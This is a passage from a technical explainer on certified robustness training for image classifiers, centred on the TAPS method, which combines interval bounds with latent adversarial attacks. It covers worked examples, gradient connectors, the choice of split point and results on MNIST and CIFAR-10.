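d = ReLU(z₁ + z₂) − ReLU(z₁ − z₂ + 1) − 2.5.

When z₂ is less than z₁ + 1, d simplifies to 2z₂ − 3.5, so the attack raises d by raising z₂. At the centre of the box, (1, 1), d is −1.5. With steps of 0.4, a fifth of each interval, the search runs as follows.

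| Estimate | Point (z₁, z₂) | d | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent attack, no steps | (1, 1) | −1.5 | 0.20 |
| Latent attack, one step | (1, 1.4) | −0.7 | 0.40 |
| True worst case | (0.5, 1.5) | −0.5 | 0.47 |
| Latent attack, two steps | (1, 1.8) | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Latent attack, three steps | (1, 2) | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| IBP through the whole network | – | 1.5 | 1.70 |

The highest value in the box is 0.5, so more steps would change nothing. An attack stuck at the centre would underestimate the worst case by 1, while a complete search overestimates it by 1. Stopping between one and two steps would happen to give the right answer.

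The search is easier in the latent space than at the input, where PGD could stall. The latent attack begins after the first ReLU layer, and it can reach the maximum from any starting point inside the box. But an attacked segment with more ReLU layers can also have flat regions.

Because the latent box contains every reachable activation, a perfect search would make L_TAPS sound. Whenever L_TAPS falls below the true worst case, the search has missed something. L_TAPS also can't exceed the IBP loss, because IBP's bounds hold for every point in the latent box. With perfect searches, the losses come in a fixed order:

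true worst case ≤ L_single ≤ L_TAPS ≤ L_IBP.

An imperfect search can make either of the two middle terms smaller than the first. A perfect search would take too much computation for training, because finding the exact maximum over the latent box is as hard as verifying the attacked segment exactly.

### Errors measured against exact values

Mao and colleagues measured how the two kinds of error balance in practice. For a small convolutional network they had trained with TAPS, they used mixed-integer linear programming to compute the exact worst case for every MNIST test image, measured by the largest logit difference rather than the cross-entropy. They then estimated the same quantity with IBP, with PGD on the input (50 steps and three restarts), with TAPS, and with SABR, which runs IBP on a smaller box around an adversarial example. According to the TAPS code page, the models in this experiment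 had a target radius of only 0.05.

IBP always overestimated the worst-case loss, as it must. SABR's mean error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was roughly a thirtieth. TAPS also had the smallest mean absolute error and the smallest variance of the four methods, so its small mean error was not just the result of large errors of opposite sign cancelling out. On their poster, Mao and colleagues describe SABR's errors as "better but large variance" and those of TAPS as "precise and concentrated". The ranking also held on networks trained with the other methods, so it did not depend on testing TAPS on its own network. It is uncertain whether the ranking holds at the radii and network sizes of the main experiments, because finding exact values there would take too much computation.

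The attack's strength had little effect on the trained network. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Mao and colleagues varied the number of steps from 1 to 100 and used one or three restarts, and certified accuracy stayed between 93.15% and 93.62%. A single step with one restart gave 93.36%, slightly above the 93.15% of IBP training. Natural accuracy was highest with single-step attacks, at 98.22%. Mao and colleagues expected stronger attacks to regularize more, which would raise certified accuracy and lower natural accuracy. The natural accuracies fit this, but the certified accuracies don't rise steadily. With one restart, five steps did worse than one, and 100 steps did worse than 20. The result is weaker evidence about deeper segments, because the attacked segment in these networks had only one ReLU layer, which makes the search about as easy as it can be.

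### Why TAPS uses boxes

On the small network, the whole overestimate comes from the latent box, since the search is complete. A tighter region might reduce the overestimate, but COLT's zonotope gives the same 0.5 on this network. Unlike COLT, TAPS trains the layers before the split through their bounds, so it needs bounds that gradient descent can improve. Mao and colleagues chose IBP because its optimization problem is well behaved.

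Training with tighter bounds gives poor results, which researchers call the paradox of certified training. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compared five ways of bounding a network. Each is a convex relaxation, which replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with a convex shape around it.

- IBP uses plain intervals throughout.
- hBox handles affine layers exactly, as a zonotope does, but encloses each unstable ReLU in an interval.
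- DeepZ is COLT's zonotope rule.
- CROWN, which some papers call DeepPoly, bounds each ReLU between two straight lines and chooses the lower line according to the neuron's bounds.
- CROWN-IBP (R) uses IBP for the intermediate bounds and CROWN for the final ones.

They trained a network with each relaxation and certified it with the same relaxation. They measured tightness on a single ordinary network as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so a larger area means a tighter relaxation.

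| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous loss | Highly sensitive | Certified, MNIST 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | no | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | no | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | yes | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | yes | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | yes | 70.2% | out of memory |

IBP is the loosest of the five but gives the best network on both datasets. The comparison with hBox shows that the optimizer must be failing to find the best weights. Jovanović and colleagues prove that hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so on any given network it certifies every image that IBP certifies. If training always found the best weights, hBox would do at least as well as IBP, because it could use the same weights. It did worse by 3.1 points on MNIST and 9.0 on CIFAR-10.

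Their explanation depends on the two middle columns. A loss is discontinuous if it can jump when a weight changes slightly. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1] and a trainable parameter w. When w is just below 0, CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by zero, so the neuron's lower bound is 1, which is exact. When w is just above 0, CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by x + w instead, and the neuron's lower bound drops to w, which is close to 0. The gradient on either side doesn't reflect this drop, so gradient descent can cross w = 0 and fail to get back.

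Sensitivity describes how complicated the bounds become as functions of the weights. If the first layer's weights shift by a distance t along the gradient, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in t. DeepZ's bounds contain the slope u/(u − l), a ratio of two quantities that both depend on t, and each further layer combines many such ratios. Jovanović and colleagues show that the result is a ratio of polynomials. For three affine layers of 100 neurons each, its degree is at most 60,000, compared with 1 for IBP. Functions of this kind can have many local optima in which training gets stuck. DeepZ's bounds have no jumps, so on this account sensitivity rules out COLT's zonotopes for training through the bounds.

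A more controlled experiment supports the claim about continuity. Jovanović and colleagues built two deliberately loosened versions of IBP. One widened every interval by a constant amount before each ReLU. The other widened it by an amount that jumped between zero and that constant as the bounds moved, which made it tighter but discontinuous. With the constant set to 1, the smooth version certified 80.0% of MNIST test images. The discontinuous version certified 81.8% when the jumps were rare but only 57.0% when they were very frequent, and its results then varied widely between runs. The benefit of tighter bounds therefore outweighed the harm from a few jumps, but not from many. The group also tried to repair the existing relaxations, but fixing one property often damaged another, and none of the modified versions beat IBP.

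De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, found that the paradox did not hold on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where training with the DeepZ relaxation gave the best results of the relaxations they tried. It also failed for perturbations limited by their Euclidean length rather than pixel by pixel. They evaluated the networks with attacks, so their results concern measured rather than proven robustness, but they suggest that boxes are a safer choice at large radii than at small ones. Mao and colleagues suspect that COLT's more precise zonotopes may be why it sometimes has higher natural accuracy than TAPS.

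### Smoothing the loss instead

If jumps and local optima are the problem, another option is to keep the tight bounds and smooth the loss. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss L(θ) with its average over random changes to the weights,

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ′), with θ′ drawn from a normal distribution around θ with standard deviation σ.

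They prove that the averaged loss is continuous and has derivatives of every order, provided the original loss doesn't grow too fast. σ must be chosen carefully. On a small convolutional network, a σ of 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum of the CROWN loss in place, 5 · 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 · 10⁻⁴ flattened the loss almost entirely.

Nobody can compute the average exactly, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways. The first, PGPE, computes the loss with a random change added to the weights and again with the same change subtracted, then compares the two losses. It repeats this for many random changes and never differentiates the bounds. They used PGPE on a small network and certified every result with the verifier MN-BaB, so the quality of the proof did not depend on the relaxation used in training.

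| Setting | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | CROWN, smoothed with PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

Smoothing raises CROWN's certified accuracy above IBP's at the two small radii, but CROWN remains below IBP at the two large ones. At 8/255, smoothing does not help CROWN at all. The shortfall may come partly from the method's crude gradients, since 256 samples cover only 128 directions, far fewer than the number of weights.

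The second method, RGS, averages ordinary gradients at two randomly changed copies of the weights. It only doubles the computation needed for training, but it isn't guaranteed to recover the smoothed gradient where the loss has jumps. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, CROWN with RGS reached 54.91% certified accuracy, compared with 45.36% for IBP and 53.81% for the best tuned method based on IBP. CROWN without any smoothing reached 53.16%, so most of the lead over plain IBP at this radius came from the tighter bounds, which agrees with the findings of De Bartolomeis and colleagues. The five-layer network has 281,000 parameters. The seven-layer networks in the main TAPS experiments are much larger (the CIFAR-10 version that Balauca and colleagues list has 17.2 million), and computing CROWN bounds while training them took too much computation. IBP-based training on the larger network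 reached 63.24%, so in these experiments being able to use a bigger network improved certified accuracy more than tightening the bounds on a small one.

### Multiplying by the IBP loss

An accurate estimate of the worst case turns out not to be enough. As the first section described, a network trained on the latent-attack loss alone resisted attacks but was nearly impossible to certify. Mao and colleagues therefore multiply the TAPS loss by the IBP loss of the whole network:

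L = L_TAPS · L_IBP.

A product is small if either factor is small. The idea is that easy images should become certifiable with plain intervals, while harder ones need only a low TAPS loss.

By the product rule, the gradient of L is L_IBP · ∇L_TAPS + L_TAPS · ∇L_IBP. Mao and colleagues add a parameter α between 0 and 1 that shifts the balance:

gradient = 2α · L_IBP · ∇L_TAPS + (2 − 2α) · L_TAPS · ∇L_IBP.

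Setting α = 0.5 gives the ordinary gradient. The TAPS paper reports the setting as a weight w = α/(1 − α), with a default of 5. This default makes α = 5/6, so the first term has a factor of 5/3 and the second a factor of 1/3. On the small network, L_TAPS is 0.97 after a complete search and L_IBP is 1.70, so the TAPS gradient is multiplied by 5/3 · 1.70 = 2.84 and the IBP gradient by 1/3 · 0.97 = 0.32. The ratio is nearly 9 rather than 5 because each gradient is multiplied by the other loss, and the IBP loss is larger.

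In practice, the trainer averages each loss over a batch of images before multiplying. Mao and colleagues prove that this reduces the gradient's variance without changing its expected value, assuming that an image's loss and its gradient are independent. Cross-entropy doesn't quite satisfy this assumption, since its gradient shrinks as the loss approaches zero. Averaging also weakens the argument about easy and hard images, because every image in a batch now has the same two multipliers, so the choice between the two losses applies to the whole batch.

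The table gives the paper's results for different weights on MNIST at ε = 0.3. With a weight of 0, training uses only the IBP gradient, multiplied by the TAPS loss. With an infinite weight, it uses only the TAPS gradient, multiplied by the IBP loss.

| Weight w | Natural accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image to certify | Test images examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
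| IBP loss alone | 97.6% | 93.37% | 93.15% | 2.3 | all |
| 0 | 97.37% | 93.32% | 93.06% | 2.7 | all |
| 1 | 97.86% | 93.80% | 93.36% | 4.5 | all |
| 5 | 97.94% | 94.01% | 93.62% | 6.9 | all |
| 10 | 98.25% | 94.43% | 93.02% | 15.7 | all |
| 15 | 98.53% | 95.00% | 91.55% | 42.8 | some |
| 20 | 98.75% | 94.33% | 82.67% | 73.7 | some |
| infinite | 98.0% | 94.00% | 45.00% | 569.7 | some |
| TAPS loss alone | 98.5% | 94.50% | 17.50% | 817.1 | some |

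Certified accuracy peaks at w = 5, about half a point above IBP training, then falls, slowly at first and then steeply. Adversarial accuracy stays near 94%, so the networks remain hard to attack, but the verifier takes longer and fails more often as w grows. For the network trained on the TAPS loss alone, the verifier got through only about 210 images within the two-day limit. Sampling error could therefore shift the 17.50% by several points, which is far too little to explain the gap to 93.62%.

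On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the peak was flatter. At ε = 1/255, IBP training gave a certified accuracy of 19.72%. TAPS gave 20.82% at w = 5, 20.89% at w = 10 and 20.44% at w = 20, so the default weight of 5 appears reasonable there too.

### When the latent attack begins

Training begins without the TAPS loss. The trainer starts with a small ε and raises it gradually to the target, because large boxes in an untrained network would grow enormously from layer to layer and produce enormous gradients. The initial weights are also scaled to keep the boxes about the same size at every depth. While ε is rising, the loss is the IBP loss plus a regularizer that encourages tight boxes and stable ReLUs. Once ε reaches its target, the trainer drops the regularizer and switches to the product of the two losses, so the latent attack starts on a network already trained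 to keep its boxes small.

On CIFAR-10, the first phase takes 80 of the 160 epochs. The learning rate falls by a factor of five at epoch 120 and again at epoch 140, so training uses the product loss at the full rate for only 40 epochs. The first phase takes 20 of 70 epochs on MNIST and 20 of 80 on TinyImageNet.

Mao and colleagues decide which version of a network to keep using TAPS accuracy, the share of images for which the network classifies every latent adversarial example correctly. Measuring it takes much less computation than running a verifier on each candidate. Its correlation with certified accuracy was 0.997 over all their CIFAR-10 models and 0.914 over their MNIST models. These correlations are high partly because they pool networks trained for different radii, whose accuracies differ widely anyway, so the average differences are more informative. On CIFAR-10, TAPS accuracy was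 on average 0.28 percentage points above certified accuracy and 0.40 below adversarial accuracy, which is within the range that contains the true robust accuracy. On MNIST, it was 1.22 points above certified accuracy and 0.33 above adversarial accuracy, so it slightly overestimated robustness on average.

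## How can a gradient pass through the latent attack?

Training a network requires the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight. For the attacked segment of TAPS, computing this is routine because the trainer can treat the latent adversarial example ẑ as an ordinary input to those layers. The weights of the bounded segment affect the TAPS loss only indirectly, by changing the bounds l and u of the latent box and therefore the ẑ that the attack finds. Training them requires the derivatives of ẑ with respect to l and u.

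These derivatives are not well defined, because ẑ is the result of a search. A small change to one bound can shift the result slightly, leave it unchanged or make it jump elsewhere. The software library CTRAIN runs the attack separately and treats the final points as constants instead of differentiating through the search. Without a further rule, the early layers would therefore get no gradient from the attack. COLT adds no such rule and freezes those layers. In TAPS, without such a rule, they would learn only from the IBP loss, which multiplies the TAPS loss.

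Mao and colleagues pass a gradient through the latent attack using a gradient connector, a rule that assigns values to the derivatives of the latent adversarial example with respect to the bounds of the latent box. They call these values pseudo-gradients.

### One coordinate at a time

By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to the lower bound of activation i is

∂L/∂lᵢ = Σⱼ (∂L/∂ẑⱼ) · (∂ẑⱼ/∂lᵢ),

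and the formula for uᵢ has the same form. Ordinary backpropagation through the attacked segment supplies the first factor. Once the sums are known, it also carries them back through the IBP arithmetic to the early weights. Only the second factor is missing. A latent box with 1,000 activations has two million such factors, one for each pairing of a coordinate with a bound.

Mao and colleagues set all of them to zero except those where i = j, which leaves 2,000. Their argument starts from a single step of PGD. In coordinate j, the step gives

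ẑⱼ = clip(zⱼ + η · sign(gⱼ), lⱼ, uⱼ),

where z is the starting point and g is the gradient there. The bounds of coordinate i don't appear in this formula, so they have no effect on ẑⱼ. The argument is rigorous for one step if the starting point is fixed. But a random start inside the box moves when lᵢ moves, and gⱼ depends on every coordinate of the start. With several steps, a similar dependence arises even from a fixed start, because clipping coordinate i changes the point at which the attack computes its next gradient. Mao and colleagues call independence a mild assumption in that case. (In an early draft they gave a looser reason, that a box holds no information about how its coordinates depend on each other.)

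The two-input network from the earlier sections shows the dependence. In its latent box, z₁ and z₂ each range over [0, 2], and the logit difference d depends on z₁ only when z₂ exceeds z₁ + 1. An attack that starts at (0.5, 1) with steps of 0.4 raises only z₂ for the first two steps. It then raises z₁ as well and ends at (1.3, 2). If the upper bound of z₂ were 1.4, z₂ could not exceed z₁ + 1 = 1.5, and z₁ would stay at 0.5.

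Between these two cases, z₁ ends at 0.5, 0.9 or 1.3, and it jumps from one value to another when the upper bound of z₂ passes 1.5 and 1.9. Anywhere else, a tiny change in that bound leaves z₁ unchanged, so the derivative really is zero. The same holds in larger ReLU networks, because the gradient of a logit difference changes only when some ReLU switches on or off. The assumption ignores the jumps, but a derivative couldn't represent them anyway.

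Jumps should be rarer in networks where few neurons switch. CTBENCH estimated on MNIST how many neurons switch when the input changes within the allowed radius, and found consistently fewer after certified training than after adversarial training. In one comparison at ε = 0.1, an IBP-trained network had a third as many switching neurons as an adversarially trained one. These counts cover only real inputs, but a latent box also contains points that no input produces.

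Ignoring the other coordinates can make the gradient badly wrong when the attack ends on a crease, where the slope changes abruptly. Suppose d = z₁ − 2|z₂ − z₁|, with z₁ in [0, 1] and z₂ in [0, 2]. (Two ReLUs can compute an absolute value.) The maximum is 1, at the point (1, 1). Raising u₁ slightly raises the maximum by the same amount, so the correct derivative is 1. Just below the crease, where z₂ is slightly smaller than z₁, the gradient of d is (−1, 2). Since z₁ is at its upper bound and moves with it, u₁ receives −1, which has the wrong sign. This gradient omits the 2 that would be added because z₂ would move with z₁ along the crease. Just above the crease, the gradient is (3, −2), and u₁ receives 3. The two errors cancel if attacks land equally often on each side, but nothing ensures that they do.

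### Three connectors

Independence leaves two derivatives to choose for each activation, one with respect to each bound. They are easiest to write using the activation's relative position t = (ẑ − l)/(u − l), which is 0 at the lower bound and 1 at the upper bound.

| Connector | ∂ẑ/∂l | ∂ẑ/∂u |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 if ẑ = l, otherwise 0 | 1 if ẑ = u, otherwise 0 |
| Linear | (u − ẑ)/(u − l) = 1 − t | (ẑ − l)/(u − l) = t |
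| Rectified linear | max(0, 1 − t/c) | max(0, 1 − (1 − t)/c) |

The constant c lies between 0 and 1. Setting c = 1 gives the linear connector, and the binary connector is the limit as c approaches 0. TAPS uses the rectified linear connector with c = 0.5.

The binary connector follows from the clipping step. It treats a coordinate that the attack has clipped to a bound as moving with that bound, and treats all other coordinates as fixed. Mao and colleagues accept this as a valid subgradient of the projection, but object that many bounds receive no gradient, because many coordinates end up inside their intervals, and that the rule is very sensitive to small changes. For example, if the attack always settles on a peak at 0.4, the derivative of the attack point with respect to the lower bound is 1 for the interval [0.4, 2] but 0 for [0.399, 2]. The rectified connector with c = 0.5 would give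 0.999 for the second interval.

The linear connector is the derivative of a point held at a fixed relative position. Such a point is

ẑ = (1 − t) · l + t · u,

and differentiating with t held constant gives 1 − t and t. This describes CTRAIN's attack surprisingly well. There, both the random start and the length of each step scale with the width of the interval. As long as the random numbers and the gradient signs stay the same, every coordinate keeps its relative position when the bounds move, and the linear connector is the exact derivative.

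However, if an attack jumps back and forth around a peak, this is true only for tiny changes to the bounds. If the bounds move further, the search keeps returning to points near the peak, which is the assumption behind the binary connector. The rectified connector is a compromise between these two descriptions.

The choice of connector often makes no difference. When a coordinate reaches a bound, all three connectors give that bound a derivative of 1 and the other bound 0. When the loss is flat in a coordinate, ∂L/∂ẑ is zero there, so every connector passes back a zero gradient. The connectors therefore differ only for coordinates that stop inside their intervals at a point where the loss still has a slope. This happens when the attack runs out of steps or oscillates around a kink in the loss.

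### Choosing c

Suppose an activation has the interval [0, 2]. Each cell below gives the derivative for the lower bound first and the upper bound second.

| Connector | ẑ = 0 | ẑ = 0.4 | ẑ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary (c = 0) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| c = 0.25 | 1 and 0 | 0.2 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| c = 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| c = 0.75 | 1 and 0 | 0.73 and 0 | 0.33 and 0.33 |
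| Linear (c = 1) | 1 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

At ẑ = 0.4, the relative position is 0.2. The rectified connector with c = 0.5 gives the lower bound a weight of 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. For the upper bound, it computes 1 − 0.8/0.5 = −0.6, which the maximum raises to 0.

When c is below 0.5, points in the middle of the interval pass no gradient to either bound. This gap covers a fraction 1 − 2c of the interval, or half of it at c = 0.25. When c is above 0.5, points in a middle zone pass gradient to both bounds, and this zone covers half the interval at c = 0.75. At c = 0.5, each point passes gradient to exactly one bound, except the centre, which passes it to neither. Mao and colleagues call this a "smooth and unique connection" on their poster. The gradient fades towards the centre, so a point near the middle has little influence on either bound.

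They wanted to avoid the overlap because the linear connector gives the far bound some gradient even when the example is very close to the near bound. IBP represents the box by a centre and a radius, and the overlap also affects the gradient for the centre. Moving the centre shifts both bounds together, so the derivative of ẑ with respect to the centre is the sum of the connector's values for the two bounds. Increasing the radius raises u and lowers l, so the derivative with respect to the radius is the upper value minus the lower one. For ẑ = 0.4, the linear connector gives 1 for the centre and −0.6 for the radius, while c = 0.5 gives 0.6 and −0.6. The radius derivative is 2t − 1 with both connectors, for any t. Going from the linear connector to c = 0.5 therefore weakens the training signal for the box's position and leaves the signal for its width unchanged.

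If l = u, the formulas divide by zero, so Mao and colleagues set both derivatives to 0.5. The bounds move together here, so the two halves add up to 1 and the gradient passes through as in ordinary backpropagation. CTRAIN gets the same result by keeping the denominator c(u − l) at or above 10⁻⁵ and the numerator of an active derivative at or above half of that. If the split comes right after a ReLU layer, many zero-width intervals will belong to neurons that are off for every allowed input. The value 0.5 has no effect on those neurons, because the ReLU blocks their gradient.

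### The connector in code

CTRAIN implements the connector as a function a few lines long. The function returns ẑ unchanged in the forward pass and uses the formulas above instead of automatic differentiation in the backward pass. Its documentation includes a warning that the result is "not a valid gradient with respect to the forward function".

Each image has a single latent box but one latent adversarial example per wrong class, so the code applies the connector to every example and adds up the results. Cross-entropy gives the example for wrong class i the weight exp(dᵢ)/(1 + Σ exp(dⱼ)), which is largest for the class closest to causing a misclassification, or furthest past that point. On CIFAR-10, each bound receives nine contributions. A coordinate that is at the centre of its interval in one example may be near a bound in another, which makes the dead point at c = 0.5 less of a problem.

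### What the two segments learn

On the small network, a complete search of the latent box can end at (1, 2), where d = 0.5. There z₂ is at its upper bound, so every connector passes its whole gradient to u₂. The loss ln(1 + exp(d)) has a slope of 0.62 at d = 0.5, and d rises by 2 per unit of z₂, so ∂L/∂u₂ is 1.24. IBP computes u₂ as the sum of the absolute values of the two weights that feed z₂ (1 and −1), so gradient descent moves both weights towards zero.

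With a learning rate of 0.08 and every other weight fixed, one step changes the two weights to about 0.9 and −0.9, and u₂ falls from 2 to 1.8. The highest d in the latent box drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The true maximum drops less, from −0.5 to −0.66, so the overestimate shrinks from 1 to 0.76. Lowering the constant at the end of d, a kind of change COLT can still make after freezing the first layer, left the overestimate at 1. A drawback of the smaller weights is that they limit how strongly z₂ can respond to any image.

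Mao and colleagues say training produces a bounded segment that minimizes approximation errors and an attacked segment that withstands the unreachable points still left in the box. The attacked segment learns to do this through ordinary adversarial training on those points. Training reduces the bounded segment's approximation errors less directly. The gradient lowers u₂ because a high u₂ raises the loss, whether or not any real input could get z₂ that high. This often tightens the boxes, but the optimizer may also find ways to lower the loss without tightening them.

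When an MNIST network was trained on the TAPS loss alone, its early layers received only the connector's gradient once the perturbation radius had reached its target. The network was accurate and hard to attack, so the pseudo-gradients clearly work as a training signal. But the verifier could certify few of its images, even though the attacked segment had a single ReLU layer and most of the network was in the bounded segment. Most of the pressure towards provable bounds seems to come from the IBP loss, whose gradient reaches the early layers without passing through the connector.

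### Evidence for the connector

Mao and colleagues trained networks with c set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and compared their natural accuracy and their TAPS accuracy, which is measured on the latent adversarial examples. The binary connector did poorly on both measures. TAPS accuracy peaked at c = 0.5, as Mao and colleagues had expected from the trade-off between missing and overlapping gradients.

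TAPS accuracy is a sensible way to compare values of c because c changes only the backward pass. All five settings use the same loss function, so a lower TAPS accuracy probably means worse gradients. TAPS accuracy is a less direct measure of provable robustness, and Mao and colleagues give no certified accuracies for the different values of c. On average, TAPS accuracy is slightly higher than certified accuracy, so a small lead at c = 0.5 might disappear under verification. They also don't name the dataset, radius or split point, or say how often they repeated the experiment. The result is stronger evidence against the binary connector than for choosing 0.5 over neighbouring values.

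The TAPS paper reports no run with the connector switched off, which would have directly measured what joint training adds. It cites TAPS's higher certified accuracy compared with COLT instead. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, TAPS reaches 93.62% and COLT 85.7%, but plain IBP training reaches 93.10% without a connector, so most of TAPS's lead must have other causes. CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is a better test because IBP training reaches only 52.85% there. TAPS leads COLT by about one point on that test (61.56% to 60.5%), but it used a much larger network.

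Later implementations seem to have kept the connector unchanged. CTRAIN lets users set c, which defaults to 0.5. CTBENCH retrained TAPS with more careful tuning, but it compared whole training methods, and its main experiments did not vary the connector.

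## Where should the network be split?

Unlike IBP and PGD training, TAPS has a split point to tune, which Mao and colleagues list among its limitations. Their default is one ReLU layer in the attacked segment. Their main experiments use CNN7, which has seven affine layers with a ReLU layer after each of the first six, so the attacked segment can contain zero to six ReLU layers. They trained a network for each split on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, attacking more layers raised certified accuracy by several points at a small perturbation radius, but not at a large one.

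### What changes when the split moves

The split determines how many layers interval errors can build up over, and these errors multiply with depth. A rough model is a chain of affine layers with 100 neurons each and no ReLUs, in which every weight has the same size w and a random sign. In two such layers, 100 paths connect each input to each output. IBP adds up the absolute values of the weight products along these paths and gets 100w². The true effect is the signed sum, whose terms mostly cancel. It averages about 8w² in size, so the IBP box is about 12.5 times too wide. With three layers, there are 10,000 paths, the signed sum averages about 80w³ in size, and the box is 125 times too wide. Each further layer multiplies this ratio by ten.

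In a chain of seven such layers, IBP would overstate the output range by a factor of more than a million. If IBP bounded only the first layer and an attack searched the resulting box, the overstatement would be about tenfold, because the attack captures the cancellations within the later layers. The overstatement is far smaller in trained networks, since training on the IBP loss removes many of the cancellations. TAPS scales the weights at initialization so that boxes are equally large at every depth, but this leaves the ratios unchanged because it shrinks the boxes and the true ranges by the same factor.

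The two-input network from the earlier sections has two ReLU layers and therefore three possible splits. Its true worst case is d = −0.5.

| ReLU layers attacked | Where the attack searches | Highest d there | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | box after the second ReLU layer | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | box after the first ReLU layer | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | the input square | −0.5 | 0 |

With a perfect search, attacking more layers never raises the estimate. IBP computes each later box from the earlier one, so the later box contains everything the earlier one can produce, and the maximum over it is at least as high. Moving the split across only a ReLU layer makes no difference to a perfect search, because ReLU turns a box into exactly the box that IBP computes, whereas IBP loses the dependence between neurons at the affine layers.

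In practice, the search gets harder as the attacked segment grows. On the small network, when the attacked segment contains no ReLU, d is a linear function of the latent point and PGD always reaches the correct corner. With one ReLU, PGD still reaches the maximum from anywhere inside the box, but with two, half of all random starts stall on the flat part of the input square. An earlier split therefore lowers the estimate both by removing overestimation and by making the attack more likely to fail.

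It also relaxes the constraints on the later layers. The IBP loss penalizes paths with opposite signs anywhere in the network. The TAPS loss evaluates the attacked segment at actual points, where opposite signs do cancel, so those layers can use such weights without raising it. Only the IBP loss of the whole network, which multiplies the TAPS loss, still pushes them towards tight bounds, and its influence also depends on the split, because each loss scales the other's gradient. On the small network with the default weight w = 5, the multiplier on the TAPS gradient is 5 times the one on the IBP gradient with no ReLU attacked, nearly 9 times with one and about 18 times with two. (The weight w is thus a second control on the same balance.)

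### The two extremes

TAPS reduces to IBP when no ReLU is attacked. The attacked segment is then at most a single affine layer, so the attack finds the same corner that IBP uses, and every gradient connector passes back the same gradient as IBP. The product of the two losses becomes L_IBP², whose gradient is 2 · L_IBP · ∇L_IBP for any w. This differs from the ordinary IBP gradient only in length.

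When the attacked segment includes all six ReLU layers, the TAPS loss involves little or no bounding. If the segment begins at the first convolution, the latent box is the input box, and every latent adversarial example is an allowed input. If the segment begins at the first ReLU layer, IBP still bounds the first convolution. Those bounds are exact for each neuron but omit the dependence between neurons.

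In both cases the method still differs from ordinary PGD training. In Mao and colleagues' training algorithm, the IBP factor of the loss covers all seven layers wherever the network is split. The method also keeps its IBP-only first phase and its separate attacks for each wrong class.

TAPS with six attacked layers produces very different networks from PGD training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, TAPS reached 75.40% natural and 61.11% certified accuracy, while the PGD-trained network from the first section had higher natural accuracy but almost no certified accuracy. At 8/255, TAPS with the same split had 51.03% natural and 34.44% certified accuracy, compared with 78.71% and roughly zero for PGD training in CTBENCH. The IBP factor and the IBP-only first phase evidently keep the network verifiable even when the attack covers every ReLU layer.

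### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows natural accuracy, certified accuracy with the complete verifier MN-BaB, and the accuracy that interval bounds certify by themselves.

| ReLU layers attacked | Natural, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | By IBP alone, 2/255 | Natural, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | By IBP alone, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.27% | 56.14% | 53.54% | 48.15% | 34.60% | 34.26% |
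| 1 | 70.10% | 57.48% | 41.86% | 49.76% | 35.10% | 32.92% |
| 2 | 70.74% | 57.39% | 40.24% | 47.28% | 33.12% | 28.94% |
| 3 | 71.88% | 58.23% | 34.41% | 48.76% | 33.12% | 29.14% |
| 4 | 72.45% | 59.47% | 31.88% | 50.19% | 34.35% | 29.14% |
| 5 | 75.09% | 61.56% | 24.36% | 50.20% | 33.72% | 28.83% |
| 6 | 75.40% | 61.11% | 24.90% | 51.03% | 34.44% | 29.97% |

At 2/255, going from zero to five attacked layers raises natural accuracy by 7.8 points and certified accuracy by 5.4, while the accuracy certified by intervals alone drops by more than half. The networks with more attacked layers are more robust, but proving it requires a verifier that tracks the dependencies intervals discard. Ranking the seven networks by interval certification almost exactly reverses their ranking by MN-BaB (the rank correlation is −0.96).

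Even MN-BaB cannot certify all of the networks' robustness. The gap between adversarial and certified accuracy, which is the share of images that Mao and colleagues could neither break nor prove safe, grows from 0.18 percentage points with no attacked layers to 1.62 with six. That is still small compared with the 77-point gap on MNIST when they used the TAPS loss alone, without an IBP factor to constrain the network.

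The first row also shows that TAPS improves on IBP by less than the main comparison suggests. In that comparison, Mao and colleagues quote a certified accuracy of 52.85% for IBP from earlier work, which puts TAPS 8.7 points ahead, but their own IBP-trained network reached 56.14%. Most of the difference between the two IBP figures probably comes from the verifier, since interval bounds alone certify 53.54% of images on their network, close to the older figure.

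At 8/255 the pattern is irregular. Certified accuracy is highest with one attacked layer, drops by two points with two, and partly recovers with more. Natural accuracy also drops with two attacked layers but ends at its highest value with six. Interval certification falls to about 29% and stays there as more layers are attacked.

### Is the optimization too hard at a large radius?

Mao and colleagues suggest that the drop at 8/255 occurs because the IBP loss begins to dominate training and because an early split makes the optimization problem too difficult.

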